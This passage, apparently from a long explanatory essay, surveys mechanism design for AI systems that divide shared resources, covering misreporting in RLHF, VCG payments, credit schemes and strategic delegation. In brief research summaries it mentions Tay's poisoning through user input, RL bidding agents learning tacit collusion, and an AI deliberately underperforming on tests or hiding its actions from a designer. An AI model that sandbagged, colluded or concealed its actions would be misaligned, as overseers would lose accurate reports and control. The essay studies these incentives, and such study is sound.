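where β is how much the person cares about the demonstration's direct results compared with the robot's later behaviour.

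If all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, every learning method is provably straightforward when β is greater than M. A misleading demonstration loses at least 1 point of direct reward, which is weighted by β, and gains at most M points from the robot. If rewards can be fractions, β must exceed M divided by the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best. For example, with rewards of up to 10 and a gap of 0.5, β must be greater than 20.

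This reasoning applies to a robot that acts for a single step. If it acts for T steps, lying could increase a person's reward by up to T × M, so β would have to be even larger. In the grid, the lying demonstrator had a reason to be honest only when β was above 100. The total reward the robot achieved for the two people then rose significantly.

Fickinger and colleagues consider three voters choosing among three options by plurality, with ties broken at random. Each voter's values for the options add up to 1. Suppose one voter values them at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and of the other two voters, one votes for the second option and one for the third. An honest vote for the first option makes a three-way tie, which is worth (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.33 to the voter on average. Voting for the second option makes it win, which is worth 0.4, so the voter does better by misreporting.

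Now suppose people vote by carrying out an option themselves, and β is 1. An honest voter gets 0.5 directly and 0.33 from the vote, for a total of 0.83. A voter who lies gets 0.4 directly and 0.4 from the vote, for a total of 0.8, so honesty is better. A voter with values of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 would still lie, because 0.9 is more than 0.83. Across all the ways to divide the point among the options, the share of cases where a voter's best choice depends on the others' votes falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

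Lying becomes less worthwhile as the number of demonstrations grows. In the earlier version, Fickinger and colleagues calculate this effect for a robot that acts once after the demonstrations. If a person's best option is worth 0.5 and their next best is worth 0.4, any plan to be truthful less than 90% of the time does worse than full honesty once there are more than 50 demonstrations. By the same reasoning, if the robot acted 100 times, it would take more than 5,000 demonstrations. People usually want to teach a robot briefly and use it for a long time, and those conditions give them the most reason to lie.

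Even honest demonstrations may reveal too little. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot carry out an option for a person only if that person hasn't chosen it before. People who prefer to have good things sooner will go through the options from best to worst. An option gets more points the earlier people choose it, and the robot makes its final choice at random, with better odds for options with more points. With M options, the best possible total is at most √(M log M) times what this method achieves, up to a constant factor. This guarantee is weak, since √(M log M) is already about 21 for 100 options.

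### Parties that write code or text

This remedy doesn't work for parties that write their reward functions. Typing a reward function, or a request to a language model, neither delivers nor uses water, even if the trust adds a zero to multiply its claim by 10. β is therefore close to zero, and Gibbard's theorem applies in full.

Demonstrations wouldn't expose every lie about the reservoir either. A farm running the sluice for itself would take 8 units whether each was worth 3 points or 30, so watching it would reveal its limit but not how much it gains per unit. It could also take all 12 units, because the extra 4 wouldn't change its reward.

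A written lie can still harm the liar if someone else punishes it. Fickinger and colleagues discuss Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from its users. In less than 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks by sending it many extreme messages. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages could harm the sender. The same idea might work for the reservoir if the parties had to publish their reward functions under their own names. But a trust that overstates the value of its water may never be found out, because that lie is harder to recognise than a racist message.

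Tay is evidence that people will feed an AI misleading input to change its behaviour, although the pranksters wanted entertainment and weren't competing for a limited resource. There is also evidence from outside AI that a cost doesn't deter everyone from manipulating a system. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2014 study in which some people worked less to qualify for a subsidy for the underemployed.

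In their own paper, Araldo and colleagues model a public authority that pays people to choose a greener option, such as public transport instead of a car. The authority estimates each person's type from past choices and bases the subsidy on that estimate. Someone who already likes the train could pretend to be a committed driver to get a larger subsidy, but would have to keep driving to be convincing, and would get no subsidy for those trips. Araldo and colleagues prove an upper limit on what a person can gain by pretending. This limit falls as the types become harder for the authority to tell apart, so imprecise estimates can discourage manipulation. Simulations with data on London travellers illustrate the effect, but they don't show how often real people would try to manipulate the subsidy.

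Araldo and colleagues consider earlier studies too pessimistic because those studies let people report a false type. The earlier studies are the better guide for parties that state their goals in code or text, because these parties can misreport a goal just by writing a false one.

### Lying when comparing answers

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People say which of two outputs they prefer, a program infers a reward function from their answers, and the model learns to score well on it. A person can misreport a preference with almost no effort, by clicking on the other output. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study what happens when some people answer strategically.

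In the model, each of k parties compares n pairs of outputs. A party's reward for an output is a weighted sum of the output's features. The probability that the party prefers the higher-reward output depends on the difference in reward, and is 73% for a difference of 1 point. A lying party answers as if its weights were different.

They give a counterexample for each of two existing methods. In both examples, plan A scores 0.5 on each of two features, and plan B scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. The first party cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), so it prefers B.

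- **Pessimistic Social Welfare** maximises a cautious estimate of the sum. If the second party's weights are (0, 1), A has a total of 1 and B has 0.75, so A wins. The first party then answers as if its weights were (1, −1). A's total appears to fall to 0.5, so B wins, and the first party gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.
- **MaxMin-RLHF** maximises the lowest return. If the second party's weights are (0.5, 0.5), A gives both parties 0.5, while B gives the second party only 0.375, so A wins. The same lie makes A look worthless to the first party, so B wins. If the AI can randomise, it picks B four times in seven, and the first party still gains.

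In both cases the liar pretends to dislike something it doesn't care about, because the other party wants it.

A single party that lies about its goal can also make the AI choose a much worse plan for the group. Suppose 10 parties each gain about 1 point from plan A and nothing from plan B, while an eleventh gains nothing from A and 0.1 from B. The eleventh party can falsely claim that a feature of B, which nobody actually values, is worth slightly more than 10 points to it. The AI then switches to B, and the true total falls from about 10 to 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the sum method can lose nearly all of the achievable total this way. Their example depends on letting one party state weights as large as all the others' combined, so a tighter cap on each party's weights would limit the loss.

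### What strategyproof learning has to give up

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that any strategyproof method will sometimes achieve at most about 1/k of the best possible total reward, where k is the number of parties. In those cases, it loses at least about 67% of the best total with three parties and 90% with ten. Collecting more comparisons doesn't change this.

Suppose each of 10 parties has a favourite option worth 1 point to it and almost nothing to anyone else. All of them value one compromise at nearly 1 point, so the compromise is worth nearly 10 points in total, while each favourite is worth about 1. By Gibbard's theorem, a strategyproof method must let one party decide, choose between two options fixed in advance, or pick at random among methods of these two kinds. A party that decides will choose its own favourite. A pair fixed in advance is unlikely to include the compromise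 if any of many options could have been the compromise.

Letting one randomly chosen party decide does about as well as this limit allows. Each of the k parties has a 1/k chance of getting its favourite outcome, so if no rewards are negative, the expected total reward is at least 1/k of the maximum.

The limit is a worst case, and the loss may be much smaller in practice. In the reservoir, letting the parties choose in random order produces an average total return of 23, or 72% of the best possible 32, because parties who choose later can use what is left over.

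### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by adding conditions and allowing a small incentive to lie. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. It estimates each party's weights from its comparisons, with a margin of error. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes the party's answers most probable.)
2. For each feature, it takes the median of the parties' weights.
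3. It scores every policy using the least favourable medians within the margins of error.
4. It chooses the policy with the highest score.

A median limits what a party can achieve by exaggerating. Suppose five parties give a feature weights of −3, −1, 2, 4 and 5. If the last party claims 50 instead of 5, the average rises from 1.4 to 10.4, but the median stays at 2.

The guarantee has three main conditions. Each party's reward must be a weighted sum of features that the designer already knows. Each party's comparisons must cover the whole range of policies, including ones nobody wants, because a party that lies might steer the AI towards them. The AI must also be able to set each feature independently of the others, so that the possible combinations form a box.

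The last condition explains how the algorithm gets around Gibbard's theorem. If the features are independent, the AI should maximize each one when its median weight is positive and minimize it when that weight is negative. The parties in effect take a separate majority vote on each feature, with only two possible results, and Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule out honest voting between two options.

Under these conditions, the most a party can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per party, so quadrupling the comparisons halves this limit. The total reward that the AI gives up has two parts. The first is proportional to √(d/k), where k is the number of parties, and shrinks as more parties join because the median of many similar parties is close to their average. The second is proportional to k√(d/n), so if the number of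 parties doubles, each must answer four times as many comparisons to keep this part the same. The method therefore suits large groups whose members each answer many comparisons better than it suits small groups, such as three parties sharing a reservoir.

A limited pool also breaks the box condition, because water sent to one place can't go to another. Suppose there is only enough water for one of two canals, and three parties value them as follows:

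| | Canal 1 | Canal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Party A | 6 | 5 |
| Party B | 4 | 3 |
| Party C | 1 | 9 |
| Median | 4 | 5 |

The AI chooses canal 2, which is worth 5 to party A. If A claims that canal 2 is worth 0, canal 2's median falls to 3, and the AI chooses canal 1, which is worth 6 to A. If there were enough water for both canals, A would gain nothing from this lie.

The median has another problem when each party cares only about its own share. In the reservoir, the farm values a unit of its own water at 3, while the town and the trust value the farm's water at 0, so the median is 0. The medians for the town's water and the trust's water are also 0. Even if all three parties are honest, the algorithm assigns no value to giving water to any of them.

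## Making honest statements pay

Gibbard's theorem covers procedures that use only the parties' statements and have to work for any preferences. A procedure can avoid its result by charging money, by giving each party a fixed budget of credits to use across many decisions, or by asking the parties for much less information.

### Charging each party for the harm it causes

The best-known payment scheme is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, or VCG, named after three economists. The AI chooses the option with the highest total of stated rewards, as under a plain sum. It then charges each party the amount by which that party's presence lowers the total for everyone else:

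payment of party i = (highest total the others could get without i) − (total the others get under the chosen option)

In the reservoir example, each point of reward counts as a dollar. If all three parties are honest, the farm gets 8 units of water, the town gets 4 and the wetland trust gets none. Without the farm, the town and the trust would get 6 units each, worth $12 to the town and $6 to the trust, or $18 in total. With the farm there, their total is only $8, so the farm pays the $10 difference.

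| Party | Water | Value to the party | Others' best total without it | Others' total with it | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | 8 | 24 | 18 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Town | 4 | 8 | 28 | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Trust | 0 | 0 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 0 |

The trust can still get 10 units by multiplying its reward function by 10, as it could under a plain sum without payments. But the others' total then falls from 32 to 6, so the trust pays 26 for water worth 10 to it. Smaller lies also reduce the liar's net gain. If the town doubles its numbers, it gets 6 units instead of 4, but its payment rises from 4 to 10 and its net gain falls from 4 to 2. If the farm claims to gain only 1.5 per unit, its payment falls from 10 to 6, but it loses 2 units of water and its net gain falls from 14 to 12.

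After paying, a party is left with its own true return plus the others' stated total, minus a number that its own statement can't change. So each party wants the AI to maximise its true return plus the others' stated total, and the AI does exactly that if the party is honest. This holds whatever the others state, so no party can gain by lying, which makes VCG strategyproof.

*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) surveys the rule and its extensions to learning agents, and identifies the second-price auction as a special case. In that auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, which is what the item was worth to the party that would otherwise have had it. The paper also shows that an honest party never ends up worse off for taking part, as long as it values every option at zero or more.

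### Unequal wealth, collusion and the money collected

VCG measures value by what a party will pay. Suppose the town needs its water badly but can afford only 50 cents a unit. If it states no more than it can pay, the trust outbids it for the last 4 units. Treating rewards as money gives the parties a common unit, but it also gives richer parties more influence. A regulator could give the town money beforehand without weakening the incentive to be honest, provided the amount doesn't depend on what the town states.

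The rule also fails when parties collude to lie. The trust gets no water when everyone is honest, so it loses nothing by claiming that water is worthless to it. If it does, the farm's payment falls from 10 to 4 and the town's from 4 to nothing. They save 10 in total and can pay the trust for its help.

If the reservoir's operator shared the 14 dollars it collects equally among the parties, they would again have an incentive to lie. If the trust claimed to gain 1.9 per unit, the water would go to the same places as before, but the farm would pay 15.4 and the town 7.6, raising the trust's third of the money from 4.67 to 7.67. Ng and colleagues discuss a variant by the economists Susan Athey and Ilya Segal in which all payments add up to zero, and a later generalisation that also withstands collusion.

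If a party already owns part of the pool, the rule can run a deficit instead. Suppose the town owns a unit of water that is worth $2 to the town and $3 to the farm. Under the usual formula, the town would hand over its unit and receive nothing. Ng and colleagues show how to adjust the payments so that both sides gain from honest trade and nobody pays if there is no trade. The farm then pays $2 and the town receives $3, so someone else must supply the missing dollar. Such a deficit could be a serious obstacle on a river such as the Nile, where upstream and downstream countries each regard some of the water as theirs.

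### A price for pollution

Economists have long used charges of this kind for pollution, where the limited pool is the amount of harm a regulator will tolerate. The regulator can tax each unit of harm, but then it has to know how much the harm costs. It can also cap the total and issue permits that polluters buy and sell, in which case it has to choose the cap, and trading sets the price.

Ng and colleagues compare these policies for two invented oil refineries. Each earns 20 cents a litre before any charge for pollution and can produce 100 million litres a day, but one emits twice as much greenhouse gas per litre as the other. If pollution is free, both run at full capacity and emit about 303,000 tons a day. A charge of $190 a ton cuts emissions to less than 29,000 tons. A cap of 15,000 permits, each allowing one ton of emissions, cuts them further.

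They then simulated selling the 15,000 permits each day through five second-price auctions of 3,000 each. In one version, each refinery bid exactly what the next batch was worth to it. In the others, reinforcement learning agents chose the bids.

| How the refineries bid | Average price of a permit | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| The value of the next batch | About $750 | $3.1 million and $5.3 million |
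| Learned, to maximise own profit | About $100 | About $9 million each |
| Learned, to maximise joint profit | $0 | $19.5 million together |
| Learned, to maximise own profit and minimise the rival's | About $550, going up and down | |

When the researchers rewarded the agents for joint profit, the agents learned to collude without exchanging messages, though each could see only how many permits both refineries held. The collusion isn't surprising given that reward, but the self-interested agents also pushed the price most of the way down. The cap limited pollution to 15,000 tons at any price. A series of second-price auctions isn't strategyproof, even though a single one is, because the result of one auction changes what the refineries will bid in the next. The experiment involved only two refineries and a single random seed, so it shows that learning agents can do this but not how often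 they would.

### Payments when an AI acts over many steps

An AI that manages a pool makes many decisions, and each one affects what is left for later. In Ng and colleagues' method, every party's agent states a value for each possible joint action at every step. The AI picks the action with the highest total and charges each agent using the VCG formula. An agent's stated value has to include the future rewards it expects, minus the future charges.

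For example, a factory makes one perishable product a day and has materials for two days. Agents A and B are present from the first day and value a product at 100 and 80. Agent C, who values it at 60, arrives on the second day. A and B get the products, in either order, and each pays 60. The second-day buyer pays because it keeps the product from C, and the first-day buyer pays because it makes the other wait and outbid C. A's net gain is 40 and B's is 20.

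Ng and colleagues prove that each agent does best by being honest if all the others are. This guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness, where honesty is best whatever the others do. The proof also assumes that every agent knows exactly how the environment works.

Even an agent that wants to be honest may not know which number to state. Ng and colleagues imagine two agents at the entrance to a narrow tunnel, with a treasure at the far end that is worth 100 to the first agent and 90 to the second. If both state these values, the first agent enters and pays 90. But suppose the first agent expects this payment, subtracts it from 100 and states 10, while the second still states 90. The second agent then gets the treasure for 10, although the first values it more. So the agents need to agree on whether their statements should allow for each other's behaviour.

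Parties may also have to discover their own values by trying things out. Ng and colleagues report that earlier work found honesty harder to secure among agents that are still learning what they want. One approach is for the shared agent to do more of the learning. After each run, the parties report the rewards they received, and the agent estimates every party's return J under different policies. It charges party i

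(highest total of the others' J under any policy) − (total of the others' J under the policy it used)

The AI must explore widely at first, because the formula requires it to know what it would have done if each party had been absent. For one class of environments, the total loss compared with the ideal version grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of runs. Halving the upper limit on the average loss per run therefore takes eight times as many runs.

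Some parties may not want to reveal their values, since a competitor could work them out from the AI's choices and the payments. A variant of VCG picks an option at random, with better odds for options with higher totals. This makes it harder to infer any one party's statement, and honesty is still each party's best strategy. However, the AI sometimes picks a worse option.

All of these rules work only if someone can collect the payments. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that there is no fundamental way to impose the rules on powerful AI agents outside platforms built for the purpose. They also warn that if one agent's welfare outweighs everyone else's combined, charging it for harm won't stop it from taking what it wants.

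### Charging groups that share a language model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply VCG to groups that share the cost of training a language model. The groups might be departments of a company, or hospitals in one city with different specialities. Each reports its size and a reward model, which is a program that scores the language model's replies. The provider then trains the language model to maximise

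(total of each group's size × its average reward) − (penalty for moving far from the original model)

The groups here compete for probability, rather than for a resource like water or computing time. The probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1, so making one reply more likely makes others less likely.

Sun and colleagues prove that, without payments, a group can nearly always gain by lying. If a group values three replies at 1, 0.6 and 0.2, it can claim that the last is worth 0, and the model will then produce more of the replies the group prefers. This works whatever the other groups report. A group that already values its least favourite reply at 0 can't tell this lie, but in most cases it can gain from a different one.

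With VCG payments adjusted for the penalty term, every group does best by reporting both its size and its reward model honestly. For many common kinds of penalty, any other payment rule that makes honesty best can change a group's payment only by an amount that the group's own report doesn't affect.

Measurement errors weaken the guarantee only slightly. If the provider's copy of each reward model is off by at most ε for any reply, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by lying. For a group of 10 with errors of up to 0.01, the most it can gain is 0.2 points, while the model can be worth up to 10 points to the group.

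To calculate exact payments, the provider has to know what model it would have trained without each group, which requires one extra training run per group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can look for a substitute among the versions it saved during the main run. This requires no extra training, but honesty may no longer be each group's best strategy. The provider can also train without each group but stop early. Honesty then remains the best strategy, but the provider may end up owing a group money.

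The experiments tested the payments with Llama 2 7B, a small language model. In one task, a group that wanted harmless replies shared the model with a group that wanted funny ones. In the other, one group cared about the quality of summaries and the other about their faithfulness to the source. A group could lie by overstating its size, or by subtracting some of the other group's reward model from its own. Both lies got the group a model it liked better when there were no payments, but with payments, honesty gave the best result in every case.

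That result was almost certain in advance, because the researchers picked the best model from a fixed set and calculated the payments by a rule that makes honesty the best strategy. The experiment is more useful as evidence that simple lies work on a real language model when there are no payments. It didn't involve people with their own money at stake.

Sun and colleagues' payments work only when the AI maximises a sum, so a provider that prefers the product or worst-off rule for fairness would need a different way to keep the groups honest.

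### Goals that bid for control

In Shabadi and Mallik's auction, a separate policy for each goal bids to control a shared agent. The payment rule is simpler. The penalty for a bid of b is ρ × b, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The "winner-pays" version subtracts this penalty only from the winner's reward, while the "all-pay" version subtracts each bidder's penalty from that bidder's reward.

In both versions, a policy's payment depends on its own bid and not on how much the others lose when it takes control, so neither version is VCG, and a policy can gain by bidding just enough to win. Shabadi and Mallik's theorems cover who wins, but don't show that bids match true values. When only the winner pays and no policy randomizes its bid, the policy with the most to gain wins in equilibrium if its gain exceeds the next-highest by more than ρ and the payment for the maximum bid is larger than any policy's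 possible gain from winning.

In an all-pay auction with at least three policies, equilibrium bids are always partly random. If the two highest gains are G₁ and G₂, and every other policy would gain less than G₂, the policy with the most to gain wins with probability 1 − G₂/(2G₁). It wins only 60% of the time when the top gains are 10 and 8, and 90% when they are 10 and 2.

The table gives the average scores in the experiments. In the cat shelter, the score is the number of feeding requests the robot met minus the number that expired.

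| | Cat shelter | Atari Assault | Atari Air Raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-pays | 49 | 556 | 3,903 |
| All-pay | 73 | 577 | 3,870 |
| One policy for all goals (best version) | −14 | 359 | 3,549 |

In the cat shelter, all the policies overbid when there was no penalty for bidding, and the robot did worse. A very high penalty discouraged them from bidding. After training with 8 cats, the robot still did well with up to 14, each served by a copy of the same policy.

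Because the auction compares goals one at a time, the robot may go to a single urgent cat in one corner when several slightly less urgent cats are waiting together in another. VCG would add up the values for the group and send the robot there if the total was higher. The experiments also don't test honesty between separate parties, since one team wrote all the reward functions and trained all the policies.

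### Private goals that change

A party's goal can change after the party states it, and the party may not use its share as it said it would. A research team might ask for computing time for an urgent medical project and then use it for something else. Tian (2026) models both problems together in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*. In the model, a designer delegates work to an AI agent, but Tian notes that the model also applies to other long-term relationships.

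In each period, the agent has private information about its goal, abilities and beliefs, all of which may change. It makes a report, may then learn something new, and chooses an action that the designer may not be able to observe. It can therefore make a false report and then choose the action that benefits it most given that report. A payment rule that makes honesty the best choice for an agent that follows instructions may fail if the agent disobeys them.

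Tian proves a version of the revelation principle, a standard result in economics. A designer can replace a complicated procedure with one in which the agent reports honestly and then follows the designer's recommendation, and still achieve the same result. The incentive to report honestly and follow the recommendation can come from how the designer treats the agent later. For example, an agent might lose access to tools or computing time if its record looks suspicious, and get more if its record is good.

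Evidence can rule out some lies, but often only exaggerations. A weak AI can't fake abilities it lacks on a test, but a capable one can deliberately do badly. Similarly, a farm can't show an inspector a well that doesn't exist, but it may be able to hide a good one.

A party with private information will lie unless it gets a better deal than it would if the designer knew everything. To limit this advantage, the designer may give some parties less of the resource than would otherwise be best. In one version of the model, this distortion shrinks by a constant factor each period, because what the party knew at the start becomes less relevant. If half of any difference in need carries over to the next period, only about 3% of the distortion remains after five periods. The distortion that comes from hidden actions may not shrink at all. These are mathematical results, and using them would require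 the designer to know how goals tend to change.

### Credits instead of money

Many groups can't or don't want to charge money for a shared resource. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (Lin, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of several university labs that share a scientific instrument. Instead of money, the labs can use an artificial currency. Each lab gets a fixed number of credits that it can spend only on booking the instrument. A lab that exaggerates its need today will have fewer credits left for a day when it needs the instrument more.

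*Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) gives a general recipe for replacing money with credits over T rounds:

1. Give each party credits in proportion to T and to its agreed share.
2. In each round, use an ordinary payment rule to decide who gets the resource, but charge in credits.
3. When a party's balance falls below the largest amount that the rule could charge it, treat its later statements as zero.

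If the rule collects at least one credit each time it hands something out, the number of credits also limits the parties' total use.

Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer showed that credits can replicate any money-based rule, with a loss of efficiency that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. Reporting honestly is then approximately the best strategy for each party. But *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) points out that converting a rule from money to credits leads to complex procedures and requires the organiser to know exactly how likely each party is to have each possible value. Parties that can't state their own values would struggle to supply this information.

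In other work, Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer therefore judged each party's result only against its own ideal. A party with a share α of the resource would ideally get it in the fraction α of rounds that it values most. Suppose four labs have equal shares of an instrument for 100 days, and one of them values 10 days at 10 points each and the other 90 at 1 point each. That lab would ideally have the instrument on its best 25 days, for a return of 10 × 10 + 15 × 1 = 115 points. Drawing lots every day would give it 47.5 points on average. This standard doesn't require anyone to compare one lab's points with another's.

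They proved that a party can secure half of its ideal return on average, whatever the others do, even if they collude against it. Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos later explained why. Suppose each of four labs gets 25 credits and must pay at least 2 for each day it books. Three of the labs have 75 credits in total, so they can block at most 37 days. If they can't tell which days the fourth lab wants most, they block about 37% of its 25 favourite days and leave it about 16. It can afford 12 of these, about half of the 25. *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023) extends this approach to parties that need a resource for several consecutive rounds, such as astronomers booking a telescope.

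A worst-case guarantee isn't enough to predict how parties will usually behave. For instance, a simpler method uses no credits. Among the labs asking for a given day, it picks the one that has had the fewest days relative to its share. This method also guarantees half of the ideal return, but Lin and colleagues report that, even with two parties, it has no equilibrium in which each asks whenever its need is above a fixed level.

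Their own method has such an equilibrium. Each lab gets slightly more credits than its share of the days, and every request uses one credit, even if the lab doesn't get the instrument. If several labs ask on the same day, the organiser picks one at random with odds set in advance. Each lab does best in the long run by asking on its favourite 25% of days, if the others do the same.

With four labs, the chance that nobody asks on a given day is 0.75⁴ ≈ 32%. The labs therefore use the instrument on 68% of days, about 17% each, and each gets 68% of its ideal return. This figure never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, for any number of parties and any shares. No method can guarantee more for the same shares, because the parties may all want the resource on the same days and not need it on others.

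If the other three labs collude, their best plan is for one of them to ask each day until their 75 credits run out. If competing requests have equal odds, the fourth lab wins half of its requests on about 75 of the days and all of them on the rest, so it still gets about 62% of its ideal return. With more labs this figure falls, but never below 50%.

Credits largely remove the effect of wealth, unless parties can sell them for cash. They are also easy to use for a party that can't put a number on its goals. In Lin and colleagues' method, a lab only has to recognise whether today is among its best 25% of days. But somebody still has to set the shares, and the instrument sits idle on about a third of days, even when a lab could have made some use of it.

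The method also relies on two assumptions about time. The parties must face many decisions, because credits have no value after the last one. If the reservoir's operator used credits for only one season, every party would spend them all. The proofs also assume that a party's need in one round is independent of its need in the next. A long drought violates this assumption, so a town could run out of credits while it still badly needs water.

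Despite these limits, organisations do use artificial currencies. *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* mentions university course allocation, food banks and cloud computing.

### Asking only what each party needs

The organiser can also stop asking how much the resource is worth to each party. Suppose the reservoir's operator asks only for each party's limit, then divides the water equally, except that nobody gets more than its limit. The farm, the town and the trust get 4 units each. The trust gets no more if it claims a limit of 100 units, and gets less if it claims a limit below 4. But the total return is 24, compared with 32 under VCG, because the farm can't tell the operator that water is worth more to it.

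Rewarding honest statements is harder with several resources. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) describes a computing cluster with 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of user B's needs 3 processors and 1 GB. Both users want to run as many tasks as possible.

A user's dominant resource is the one its tasks need the largest fraction of. Each of A's tasks uses 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of B's tasks uses 3/9 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is processors. The rule gives both users the same share of their dominant resources and makes that share as large as possible. A runs 3 tasks with 3 processors and 12 GB, and B runs 2 tasks with 6 processors and 2 GB. Each then has two thirds of its dominant resource, and no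 processors are left for more tasks.

If A misstates what its tasks need, it ends up with too little of one resource or the other. In this table, a user can run part of a task.

| What A claims each task needs | What A gets | Tasks A can actually run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 processor, 4 GB (true) | 3 processors, 12 GB | 3 |
| 1 processor, 5 GB | 2.6 processors, 12.9 GB | 2.6 |
| 2 processors, 4 GB | 4.5 processors, 9 GB | 2.3 |
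| 1 processor, 3 GB | 3.6 processors, 10.8 GB | 2.7 |

Ghodsi and colleagues prove that no user can gain by misstating its needs. Both users also run more tasks than they would with half the cluster each, which would let A run 2.25 tasks and B 1.5.

The worry about lying arose because cluster users had already found ways around simpler rules. One Yahoo cluster had separate slots for "map" and "reduce" tasks, two stages of a common way to process large data sets. A user noticed that map slots were scarce and wrote jobs that did the map work in the reduce stage. A large search company gave dedicated machines to users who could guarantee to keep them busy. Some users then added infinite loops to their code to make the machines look busy, so measuring how much each party uses is not always safer than asking what it needs.

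Dominant resource fairness is strategyproof because it assumes that every task needs resources in fixed proportions. If A could trade memory for processors, or some of its tasks mattered more than others, a short list of needs wouldn't describe A's private goal. The rule would also treat an urgent medical calculation and a routine backup the same if both used the same resources.

It also relies on the organiser knowing who the parties are. If the wetland trust registered as two trusts, an equal division of the reservoir would give each of the four apparent parties 3 units, so the trust would get 6 instead of 4.

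## When each party has its own AI

The rules in the previous section need an organiser to collect the parties' statements and divide the pool. If there is no organiser, or the parties don't trust one, each party can have its own AI take water, fish or computing time on its behalf. Only that AI then reads the party's reward function.

A party can sometimes do better by giving its delegate a goal the party doesn't share than by describing its private goal accurately. The other delegates adjust to what this one does, so the choice of reward function also changes their behaviour.

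### Managers with the wrong goal

Economists first studied this idea in companies. As Meccheri and Fanti (2012) recount, economists had long suspected that managers of large companies pursue sales as well as profit. In the mid-1980s, John Vickers, Chaim Fershtman and others considered whether owners might want this. In their models of what economists call strategic delegation, each owner first chooses an incentive scheme, such as a bonus based on both profit and sales, and then the managers compete.

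Suppose two companies sell the same product, and its price falls as their total output rises. If one company pays its manager a bonus on sales, the manager produces more than the amount that would maximise profit. The rival's manager then does best by producing less, which leaves more of the market to the first company. If the owner ran the company and announced a plan to overproduce, the rival would have little reason to believe it, because the owner would want to cut back later, whereas a manager who earns a bonus on every sale would not have that reason to cut back.

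Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, show that when companies choose how much to produce, every owner pays the manager more for extra output than it adds to profit. When companies choose prices, owners pay less for extra output than it adds to profit, which makes managers less aggressive. Both owners benefit from managers who keep prices high, because when one company raises its price, the other usually does well to raise its own. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, likewise finds that delegation makes competition over quantities fiercer and brings competition over prices closer to collusion. Taking from a limited pool is usually more like competition over quantities.

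### A game between the parties

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study the same problem with learning software in place of managers. Their model works as follows:

1. Each party gives its delegate one or more numbers, such as the cost of using the resource. The party knows the true numbers, but the delegate knows only what the party states.
2. The delegates play the same game T times. After every round, each delegate sees what all of them did and chooses its next action, trying to maximise its return according to the stated numbers.
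3. Each party receives the average return from those rounds, calculated from its true numbers.

The parties' choices of what to state form a second game, which Kolumbus and Nisan call the meta-game. They call it manipulation-free if every party being honest is a Nash equilibrium.

The delegates minimise regret. A delegate's regret is the extra return it would have earned by playing the best single action, judged in hindsight, in every round. As a regret-minimising delegate learns, its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Many standard learning methods achieve this.

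The average behaviour of these delegates gets close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of play in which no delegate could have gained by always repeating one action. If the game has only one such equilibrium, every combination of regret-minimising delegates approaches it. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that when a game has several, the average behaviour of some delegates keeps moving from one to another, so they concentrate on games with only one.

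### Two farms and one aquifer

One of their cases involves two companies choosing how much to produce. The same arithmetic describes two farms that pump water from one aquifer. If the farms pump x and y units, each unit yields a crop worth 1 − (x + y), because heavy pumping lowers the water table and both farms get less from every unit. Pumping a unit costs 1/2, so the first farm's return is

x × (1 − x − y − 1/2)

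A delegate that believes the cost is c does best by pumping x = (1 − c − y)/2. If both farms state the true cost of 1/2, the delegates settle at 1/6 unit each, and each farm earns 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36.

Suppose farm A tells its delegate that pumping costs only 3/8. This has the same effect as paying a manager a bonus of 1/8 per unit. The delegate pumps more. Farm B's delegate never sees the false cost, but it finds the aquifer less productive and pumps less. They settle at 1/4 for farm A and 1/8 for farm B. Farm A earns 1/4 × (1 − 3/8 − 1/2) = 1/32, which is more than the 1/36 it earns when its delegate has the true cost.

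Farm B can do the same. The meta-game has one equilibrium, where both farms state a cost of 2/5.

| What the farms state (A, B) | Units pumped (A, B) | Total pumped | Returns (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 (honest) | 1/6, 1/6 | 0.333 | 1/36, 1/36 |
| 3/8, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/8 | 0.375 | 1/32, 1/64 |
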